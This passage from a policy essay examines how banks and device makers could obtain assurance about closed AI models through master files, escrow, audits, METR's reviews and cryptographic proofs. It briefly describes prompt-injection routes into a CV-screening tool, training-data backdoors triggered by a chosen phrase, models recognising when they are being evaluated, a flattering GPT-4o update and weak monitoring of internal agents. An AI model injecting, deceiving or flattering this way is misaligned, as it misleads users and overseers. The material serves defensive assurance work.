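The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments and describes their advice as widely varied. FDA had asked 26 questions, and only one was about the master file.

Several comments concern who should answer for a device's safety, which affects how useful a master file would be. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, and argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

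The argument is reasonable as it applies to doctors, but it is incomplete. When a device runs on another company's foundation model, that company knows more about the model than the device maker does. FDA's proposal keeps all the responsibility with the device maker and lets the model provider choose whether to file. If the aim is to give responsibility to those who know most, a voluntary file that the device maker can't read does little to achieve it.

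The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has members on both sides of this relationship, and its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers, health systems and foundation model providers. The Chamber wants FDA to judge a device by the specific clinical tasks it performs and to avoid broad claims about its "competency". It says an evaluation should identify where the system performs reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards.

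If FDA follows that advice, the general benchmark scores in a master file will lose some of their value, because a reviewer can learn little about a model's performance on one narrow task from its average on medical exam questions. The list of failure modes would become more useful, because a reviewer could identify which known failures are relevant to the task and ask the device maker what it has done about them.

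Innolitics suggests that model developers could help their customers by publishing this kind of information in their model cards. Publishing is the simpler solution for scores and limitations, and it would also help hospitals. It wouldn't help with the training data mixture or working attacks, so some need for a confidential file would remain. FDA asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile, given that providers have "limited incentive to disclose".

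### Whether Europe could copy it

EU law has no equivalent of the master file for AI models. The technical file that a model provider keeps for the authorities under Article 53 of the AI Act already overlaps with much of FDA's list, but it isn't linked to a particular product. There is no letter of authorization, and a system provider can't refer to the file to support its own compliance.

Article 25(4) doesn't supply that link, because it requires the supplier to give the information to the system provider. Schnurr therefore finds no independent legal basis there for a regulator channel. A model provider that gave its bias tests to a national authority but not to the bank would help the authority without meeting the article's requirement.

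Legislators can solve this by following the medicines directive. It expressly allows an ingredient's manufacturer to send the confidential details straight to the authorities, and in the same passage requires the manufacturer to give the drug company the information it needs. The AI Act includes the obligation to the customer but has no provision expressly allowing the provider to send the rest to the authorities. Adding one would take a fairly short amendment, but legislators changed Article 25 only in July 2026 and may not want to reopen it soon.

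A two-part file could probably work without an amendment. The model provider would satisfy Article 25(4) by giving the bank an applicant's part that was complete enough for the bank to comply. In the same contract, it would agree to send the restricted part to an authority on request. The restricted part would add to the provider's duty to the customer, so nobody would need to argue that it replaced that duty. A fully closed file on the American pattern couldn't avoid an amendment this way. Official guidance could confirm that Article 25(4) allows a two-part file, but it couldn't excuse a provider from giving the bank information that the bank needs.

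A study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung proposes a voluntary "model reference repository". This could help model providers meet their duties to system providers if system providers could read the entries, but it would run into the problem with Article 25(4) if only authorities could. Because the repository would be voluntary, it would also contain only what model providers chose to put in it.

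### Uses that no regulator reviews before sale

The larger obstacle is that FDA opens a master file only when a company applies for permission to sell a product. For most high-risk uses in the EU, companies don't apply for permission, so a regulator would have no occasion to open the file.

A bank that builds a CV-screening tool assesses the tool itself under Article 43 of the AI Act. It prepares the technical documentation, declares that the tool complies and registers it in an EU database. No authority examines the tool before the bank starts using it. The same is true of credit scoring and most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, with some biometric systems as the main exception. American employers don't need federal approval for a hiring tool either.

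No one would therefore read a master file for the CV tool unless something went wrong. If rejected applicants complained of discrimination, the file might help a national authority investigate, because it would contain the provider's test results from the time of the launch, which the provider could no longer alter. But the authority can already get information about the model through the AI Office, so the main gains would be speed and a reliable date on the documents.

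Regulators could read the file earlier in a few cases. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. A bank could bring its CV tool to a sandbox, and the model provider could show the authority the restricted part of its documentation there. This would be a sensible trial of the idea, because the two firms and the authority would already be working together, but sandboxes could only ever cover a small share of the tools on the market.

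If authorities reviewed every high-risk system before sale, they would read the model providers' files. But they would need enough specialists to assess thousands of hiring, credit and education tools, and EU legislators have just postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities weren't ready. It would be strange to build an approval system for hiring software mainly so that someone could read the model provider's file.

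Medical devices are the one large field where the EU has a review before sale, but the reviewer usually isn't a public authority like FDA. Except for the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices against the law. Many of these bodies are private companies. In Europe, the provider of a diagnostic model would therefore often have to entrust its master file to a company that the device maker pays.

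## The case for a neutral third party, from chip design escrow to outside audit

A supplier and its customers can hire a neutral third party by contract, without waiting for a law requiring review of the product before sale, so the arrangement could cover a CV-screening tool as easily as a heart monitor. Schnurr thinks the arrangement is particularly suitable where some companies don't consider regulators the best custodians of their secrets. He also thinks the AI Office's voluntary contract terms could include standard wording for it.

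An escrow agent stores a company's confidential information and releases it only if something goes wrong, while an auditor reads the information and gives customers a conclusion. Chip companies use escrow, and customers of car suppliers and cloud services mostly rely on audits.

### What the buyer of a circuit block receives

A company that sells phone chips licenses many of the circuits in them from other companies as ready-made blocks, such as a processor core from Arm or a USB controller from Synopsys, and connects them. Engineers call these blocks "IP", for intellectual property.

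Some suppliers deliver a block as source code, which describes the circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog. The buyer's software then turns the code into a layout for whichever factory will make the chip. Other blocks come as a finished layout for one factory's process. The buyer may then get only the block's outline, the positions of its connections and a model of its timing, and the factory inserts the full layout just before production. In this arrangement the factory already acts as a trusted third party, because it sees both companies' designs while the buyer never sees inside the block.

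Either way, the buyer also gets instructions for connecting the block and tests to run once it is in place. But the supplier may go out of business during the chip's production run, which can last ten years or more, and the block may have a flaw that shows up only inside the buyer's chip. Escrow deals with the first risk.

### How escrow works

An escrow agreement has three parties: the supplier, the customer and an agent that holds the secret material. For example, a small firm might license a camera interface to a maker of car chips. The firm gives the agent the source code, build scripts, tests, internal documentation and a list of the software tools an engineer would need. It makes a new deposit with each release.

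The customer can pay the agent to verify the deposit. Agents use different names for the levels, but they usually run roughly as follows:

1. The agent confirms that the files open and match the supplier's list.
2. It rebuilds the product from the deposited files.
3. It compares the result with the version the customer actually uses.
4. It runs the rebuilt product to see whether it works.

Each level costs more than the one before, and many customers stop at the first. A vital script may be missing, and these customers will find out only after the supplier's engineers have gone.

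The contract lists the events that allow release. Insolvency is the standard one, and most agreements also cover a supplier closing its business or ending support that the customer is still paying for. To request release, the customer writes to the agent, who tells the supplier. The supplier then has a short period to object, often ten working days. If it objects, the agent normally keeps the deposit until an arbitrator or court decides. After release, the customer may use the material only to maintain its own products. In the US, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep its rights to licensed technology, including rights under a related escrow agreement, when a bankrupt supplier tries to abandon the licence.

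The customer learns nothing about the design until release. Verification doesn't change this, since the agent checks that the deposit is complete, not that the product is safe. A block with a dangerous flaw can pass all four levels, because the agent will rebuild the flaw along with the rest of the design. Escrow keeps a product going after its supplier has gone, but the customer learns nothing about safety from it while the supplier is in business.

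The parties to an escrow agreement could deposit test records as well as code, and add a serious accident to the events that trigger release. As with a master file, an investigator would then have a dated copy that the supplier could not edit. This would have made Takata's fraud harder to hide once inflators began to burst, although a supplier that lies to its customers from the start can also deposit false records.

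### Files that a buyer can run but not read

The car-chip maker has to simulate the camera interface with the rest of its chip long before the chip is manufactured. Simulation software normally needs the interface's source code. A standard called IEEE 1735 lets the supplier encrypt the code so that the software can use it without letting the buyer's engineers read it.

The supplier encrypts the design with a new key. It then encrypts that key separately for each simulation tool it trusts, using a public key from the toolmaker. Only the tool has the matching private key, so only it can open the design. The tool runs the simulation and shows the engineers the signals going in and out of the block, plus any internal signals that the supplier has agreed to reveal.

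In 2017 researchers at the University of Florida found serious weaknesses in this standard. They could recover an entire design without the key by changing encrypted files and watching how a tool responded. They could also alter an encrypted design, for instance by adding a hidden malicious circuit, without the tool detecting the change. A file that is usable but unreadable is still possible, but a supplier that relies on one has to trust the standard and every toolmaker that implements it.

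Like the chip engineers, a bank that sends CVs to a closed model through an API can give the model any input and study the output, but can't look inside. The API protects the secret better than the engineers' encrypted file does, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. But the engineers can rerun a test on exactly the same file next year. Without technical proof of which model produced an answer, the bank has to trust the provider's claim that the model hasn't changed.

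### Describing the dangers without the design

Simulation shows the buyer only the problems that its tests trigger. Suppliers of blocks for car chips therefore usually add a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a large table that lists how each part of the block can fail, how often each failure is expected, what its effect would be and what share of the faults the block's own protection catches. One row might record that a memory fault corrupts an image and that an error-checking circuit detects 99% of such faults. The buyer includes these figures in its safety calculation for the whole chip.

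A table like this would suit a model less well than it seems. Engineers can estimate how often radiation will flip a bit in a memory, because such faults are random and follow known physics. But a model that undervalues foreign degrees may do so nearly every time a CV lists one. Its failure rate depends on how many applicants have foreign degrees, which the bank knows and the provider doesn't. The provider could still describe the failure mode, report the error rate on a stated set of test CVs, and leave the bank to work out how often the failure will affect its applicants.

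The industry has a format for security information that is closer to what a bank needs. Accellera, a standards body run by chip and design-software companies, published SA-EDI (Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration) in 2021. A supplier uses it to list what an attacker might want, such as a stored encryption key, and the connections through which an attacker might reach it. The supplier also states what is at stake, such as whether the key must stay secret or unaltered, and can link the concern to a catalogue of known types of weakness. The file contains none of the design, but it is machine-readable, so the buyer's software can check whether the finished chip exposes one of those connections.

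The same approach for a model in a hiring tool might look like this:

| What needs protection | Where an attacker could reach it | Concern | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant's score | The CV's text, including text that people can't see | Applicants could raise their own scores | Remove hidden text before the model reads the CV |
| Other applicants' data | Requests that contain several CVs | One CV could make the model reveal another | Send one CV per request |
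| The bank's instructions to the model | Links and attached files | Text from outside could override the instructions | Block links, and test how the tool handles attachments |
| The screening service | Very long or damaged files | One applicant could slow or stop the tool | Limit the size of files |

A provider could give this sort of warning to every customer, and perhaps even publish it, because nobody could copy a working attack from it. Like the safety manual for a car part, it covers only the dangers the supplier has thought of.

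A bank would still want to know whether its filter stops the attacks that work, which neither company can easily test alone. The provider could give its collection of working attacks to a neutral tester, who would run them against the bank's tool and tell the bank how many got through and of which kind. The tester would have to use a separate copy of the tool and delete its logs, because otherwise the bank's own records would contain every attack in full. If 12 of 200 attacks succeeded, the bank would know that its filter needed work, but not exactly which sentences to block.

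### One audit for many customers

TISAX, the car industry's scheme for sharing security audits, has run since 2017. ENX, an association of car makers and suppliers, manages it and approves the audit firms. The firms all work from a common questionnaire written by VDA. A supplier picks one of these firms and pays for the audit. For less sensitive work, the auditor mainly checks whether the supplier's own answers are plausible, and for more sensitive work it inspects the site. The result is usually valid for three years. The supplier then uses ENX's online platform to choose which customers may see the result and in how much detail.

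TISAX saves a supplier with 30 customers from going through 30 similar audits. But it covers information security, such as whether a supplier keeps photographs of an unreleased car away from visitors, so it doesn't assure a customer that the supplier's brakes work.

Cloud customers rely on a similar document, the SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The Type 2 report lists each test and any exceptions, such as 2 of 25 former employees keeping their access for a week after leaving.

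Companies normally give SOC 2 reports to customers only under a confidentiality agreement, and can publish a shorter version called SOC 3. Another feature worth copying is the full report's list of controls that customers must operate themselves for the company's own controls to work, much like the assumptions of use in a car part's safety manual.

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer business customers SOC 2 reports, from which a bank can learn whether an outside auditor is satisfied with how they control access to its data, but not whether the model marks down women's CVs. Even SOC 2's processing integrity criterion is mostly about whether a system processes data completely and as intended. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is somewhat more relevant, but its auditors assess a company's procedures rather than a particular model's answers.

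An audit of this kind would need criteria for judging the model itself. For hiring, an industry group could agree on a set of tests, such as swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs, and the auditor could run them or check the provider's results. Every customer, including small recruitment agencies that could not afford their own audit, would get the same report.

### What a model provider could deposit

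Escrow for a model could cover several things, and they differ in who would be able to use them:

| Deposit | Who could use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and the software that runs them | A cloud company, or a firm with suitable servers | Keeping the tool in service |
| Safety filters and standing instructions | Whoever runs the model | Making the copy behave like the original |
| Test questions, results and known failures | Any competent evaluator | Showing what the provider knew, and when |
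| Training data and training code | Another large AI developer | Rebuilding or changing the model |

The weights would be the hardest to handle. A leading closed model runs on many specialised chips at once, so an escrow agent that only stores files could not run it to check that the deposit works. Releasing the weights would cause worse problems. If a provider with thousands of customers failed, each customer could claim a copy of the provider's most valuable asset on the same day, and the provider's creditors would presumably go to court to stop them. Customers would also receive weights that most of them couldn't run and might not be able to keep secure.

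It would make more sense to release the model to one cloud company, which would keep it running for existing customers for a fixed period. Hosts such as Amazon already run other developers' models, so the deposit might be little more than a licence to keep doing so. A firm that uses an openly released model doesn't need this arrangement, because it can keep its own copy.

Some software escrow firms now advertise escrow for AI models. The service is realistic for a small company whose model fits on an ordinary server, and it works much as it does for other software. None of the leading developers of closed models appears to offer customers this kind of escrow.

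The nearest thing to escrow is Anthropic's commitment, made in November 2025, to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. This would let it bring back a model years later, for example to investigate why a hiring tool rejected someone. But Anthropic keeps the weights itself and has not promised customers that they can use them, so a bank whose tool depends on a retired model gets no extra time. The commitment also ends with the company, which is when an escrow customer would need the deposit.

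Test records are a better candidate. They take up little space and need no special hardware, and a regulator could find answers in them after an incident. But a bank wouldn't learn anything from them before then unless the agent was also allowed to read them and report.

### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of a third party reading a model provider's secrets comes from METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that its models could cause catastrophic harm, and kept a fuller version private. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the public version runs to 186 pages and discloses that a safety filter had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

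Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the private version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right to rate the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

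The most important part of the review for disclosure is about monitoring, the software and staff that watch what the company's own AI agents do. The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who carefully read all 186 public pages would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

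This strongly supports using a neutral reader and also shows how little such a reader can pass on. Anyone can now learn from the review that the monitoring deserves less trust, but not what went wrong in the examples, which they would need to know to judge whether similar gaps affect them.

The review was also fairly brief and rested entirely on Anthropic's own report, so the reviewers could test the company's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Access was somewhat broader in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions.

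### More access, and more redaction

Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic doesn't publish everything for the usual reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial secrecy.

Anthropic has provided six METR researchers with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic has given up its veto but can still redact a few agreed categories of information, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

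The first big test came in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

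Even with so much missing, readers learned something they could not have found out alone. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

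A bank would similarly benefit from a third party who can compare the private and public versions of a provider's bias results. A public summary that reports "no significant difference between groups" could be honest, or could describe a difference that just missed the provider's own cut-off.

Auditors could also easily copy METR's statements about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The same statement about a hiring model would tell the bank quite a lot without revealing any secrets. If the auditor could not make it, the bank would know to ask more questions.

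### Who guards the secrets and who pays

A third party's files can attract hackers just as a regulator's can. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill (METR, 2026). In May they probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

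Who pays the evaluator is a more familiar problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Suppliers also pay for their own TISAX and SOC 2 audits, so this arrangement doesn't rule out useful work. But those auditors follow published criteria, which make it harder to go easy on a client. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

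The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report on a popular model could reduce that income. Its experience with those businesses could also make it better than a research group at spotting what would go wrong in a bank.

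### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will bring in outside auditors. The six US companies signed an accord in September 2026 and have now agreed dates for carrying it out, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

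The auditors start a month before the standards they might audit against are due, which is a little odd. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to show the results to its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral aren't among the six, so a bank that rents a model from one of them could have a supplier that nobody has promised to audit.

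Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an outsider could check. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her argument is convincing for that risk but much less so for hiring, where a competent auditor could confirm or refute a claim such as "The model's scores change by less than 1% when we swap male and female names on these 5,000 CVs."

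### Whether a downstream firm could rely on either

A bank could put METR's reviews in its compliance file as evidence that it chose its supplier carefully, but they would do very little to show that the bank's CV tool is accurate or fair. The reviews are about catastrophic risk. The outline of Anthropic's report shows that the company considers such harm more likely to come from its internal use of its models than from customers' use. A model could pose no catastrophic risk and still reject good applicants because they have had unusual careers.

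The White House auditors might look at subjects closer to the bank's needs, but there is no sign yet that they will. Their reports may also be written only for the company that hired them. If an auditor made a careless mistake, a bank that had relied on a report not intended for it would probably struggle to recover its losses.

To be usable, an audit report would have to specify the model version and how it is hosted, describe the tests for hiring and list the exceptions. It would also have to identify customers as intended readers and state whether anything the auditor left out could matter to them. The bank could require all of this in its contract with the model provider and receive the report under the same confidentiality terms as a SOC 2 report. No leading model provider appears to offer such a report for hiring.

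## The case for testing and technical proof instead of disclosure

A bank that can't get an audit report on the model can still test its own hiring tool. The argument for testing is that a downstream firm needs evidence about its finished system and can do without the model's history, since the provider's choice of training data matters only if it affects the results. Applicants care whether the tool ranks them accurately and fairly, and the bank can measure that by running CVs through it.

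Testing has some clear advantages over disclosure. It covers the whole tool, including the bank's filters and its instructions to the model, while model documentation describes only one component. Unlike Takata's customers, the bank doesn't have to believe a supplier's reports. The provider doesn't have to reveal anything, which is presumably why the idea appeals to providers. Schnurr accepts that a firm can in principle measure performance without the supplier's help.

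### FDA's exam for medical devices

The most developed official version of this idea is in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which also contains the master file proposal. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA is considering an assessment inspired by how health systems evaluate and credential clinicians. The assessment of the finished device would have two stages.

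The first stage, benchmarking, puts the device through a fixed set of reusable tests. Digital Health Insights compares it to a doctor's board exam and lists five areas: clinical knowledge, analytic capabilities, safety behaviour, communication, and consistent performance across different populations. The chest-pain tool from the earlier example would have to recognise a possible heart attack and send the patient to hospital.

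The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the device also works with real users and patients. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out options that include running the device on past patients' data, having clinicians judge its answers, conducting a full prospective study, and shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. A bank could do much the same by running its tool on last year's applications, or during a live recruitment round without showing recruiters the scores.

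FDA hasn't settled how many cases either stage would need, and it asks for advice on this. Lenz also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set the design requirements that would determine the pass mark. A bank has the same problem, because it must define a failure before it can count failures. A CV tool that misses a degree has clearly failed, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether it should have ranked one candidate above another.

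FDA acknowledges the main weakness of the approach, which is that a generative device can receive so many different inputs that testing a representative sample may not be practical. FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. It has suggested this trade for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to make it.

### How many tests are enough

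If the tool fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If the tool passes 300 tests without a failure, the bank can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. To show that the tool fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the bank needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 47,000 tests in total, and with two, about 63,000.

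The calculation assumes that each test is a random draw from the cases the tool will handle, which is rarely true of test sets. If the bank creates 30,000 CVs by filling in 100 templates, and the model tends to misread either all the CVs from a template or none of them, the bank effectively has closer to 100 tests. These would only rule out a failure rate above 3%.

Averages can also hide failures in small groups. If 2% of applicants have foreign degrees, a random sample of 30,000 CVs will include about 600 of them. A clean result then rules out a failure rate above 1 in 200 for that group, which is 50 times weaker than the figure for the whole sample. The formula doesn't help against deliberate attacks, because a dishonest applicant doesn't choose words at random.

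Finally, the tester has to notice each failure. A computer can compare the scores of two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, so 30,000 tests of that kind take fairly little work. Checking whether the tool has judged an applicant sensibly is much harder. If a recruiter needs three minutes per CV, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

### What testing from outside misses

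Some failures depend on a rare trigger. In *Sable*, for example, Solberg (2026) built a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that calculates only in whole numbers, and tested each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a one-token prompt. Without one safeguard, seven rare tokens pushed the calculation outside its permitted range. Adding the safeguard changed no result on two standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not have revealed the problem.

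An attacker can also plant a trigger in a model by tampering with its training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About the same number was enough for every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters. A tester who didn't know the phrase would see the model behave normally.

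Public tests also suffer from contamination, meaning overlap with training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) examined a well-known test in which models fix bugs in real software. Given only a description of the bug, the best models could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time. On software outside the test, the figure was at most 53%, which suggests that the models had partly memorized the answers. A bank can mostly avoid this problem by testing models on its own unpublished CVs, but not when it compares models by their published scores.

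Other weaknesses are known only inside the provider. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but formal evaluations and trials with users had looked good. An outside firm running similar evaluations would probably have approved the update too, without knowing about the testers' doubts.

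A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of test questions and real conversations. The best models distinguished the two far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Models with this ability could change their behaviour during tests, though the paper doesn't show that they did.

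Artificial tests can mislead even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. In a 2025 study of hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias worked well in bare test prompts. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a limit on how many candidates to accept, models recommended interviews at rates that differed by up to 12% between groups. A bank should therefore test with the exact instructions it will use for real applicants, and it is better placed to do this than the model provider.

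### Deeper access and signed results

There are several technical compromises between sending CVs to a closed model and reading the provider's files. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from FAR.AI, covers methods for checking AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights.

The simplest option is to give the tester deeper access to the model, under supervision and on the provider's computers. The tester can then do things that ordinary customers can't, such as switching off safety filters or seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. Suppose two CVs differ only in name and the model scores both 7 out of 10. The probabilities might show that a 7 was almost certain for one CV, while a 6 was nearly as likely as a 7 for the other. Because each test yields more information, the tester can find a small bias with fewer CVs. The bank would have to negotiate this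 access, since the technical access in Article 25(2) doesn't extend to a model supplier's customers.

Such access still requires the provider to trust the tester, and everyone else to trust the tester's report. Secure hardware can reduce both problems. Many processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

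1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the software that will score the answers.
2. A fresh enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement of what it is running. The provider and the auditor both check the statement.
3. The provider sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. The chip signs an attestation linking that score to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, which goes into a public log.
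5. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the customer can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The last step matters because a good score is of little use to the bank if the provider serves a different model. It also requires the provider to run the model in secure hardware every day, not just for the test.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into an enclave on an ordinary processor. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). At those rates, 30,000 tests of 500 tokens each would cost about $870 and take 94 days on one machine, compared with $18 and less than a day on the GPU. The compressed model got 51.4% of the questions right on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed model got 58.9%, although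 compression wasn't the only difference between the two set-ups.

Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor. The researchers expect that GPUs with secure modes could cut the total to about five times the normal cost, but they noted in 2025 that these modes couldn't yet spread one model over several GPUs, which the largest models need. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false score less likely, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

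### Proof without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof with a short program without learning anything else about the weights.

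A provider can prove a test score by proving the model's answer to each question and then adding up the results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed this for private models and included racial bias among its examples. It also proposed checking the model's fingerprint again in everyday use, so that customers know they are getting the model that was tested.

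Until recently, such proofs were too slow for models of useful size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported times of 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

A large advance came the following month with FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU can handle about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

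| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times a normal GPU | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal use | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times normal use | Yes |

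Proving the results of a bias test is now manageable. At FlashProve's measured speed, one GPU could prove the results of 30,000 tests of 1,024 tokens in a little over three days, though the proofs would fill more than 500 gigabytes. That speed depends on processing requests in batches. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a single proof takes 58.8 seconds, so running the tests one at a time would take about 20 days. Proving every answer in daily use is less practical, because few customers would pay 72 times the normal price.

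Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default confirms only one token, the model's most likely next one, and that the text can't exceed 1,024 tokens. This is enough to test a tool that reads a one-page CV and answers with a single digit, but not one that reads a long CV or writes an assessment, unless the provider uses an optional, looser check of the whole reply.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves entire replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A provider that proved 30,000 test results one by one would have revealed its weights before it finished. Sable is therefore meant for open models, whose weights are already public.

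Both systems also apply their proofs to a slightly altered model. Normal models use rounded decimal arithmetic whose results can vary with the hardware, so the developers replaced it with exact whole-number arithmetic. FlashProve's version picks a different next token from the original at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's does so at about 14% for its main test model. The effect on overall accuracy can be small. On two newer models, Sable's version scored within two percentage points of the original on standard tests. Still, the provider would have to serve the altered version to customers, because otherwise the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one they use.

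Some checks require less computation but reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a few randomly chosen paths through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof includes the weights along those paths. With *Maverick*, the provider does no work beyond running the model, but the customer has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data, including part of the model.

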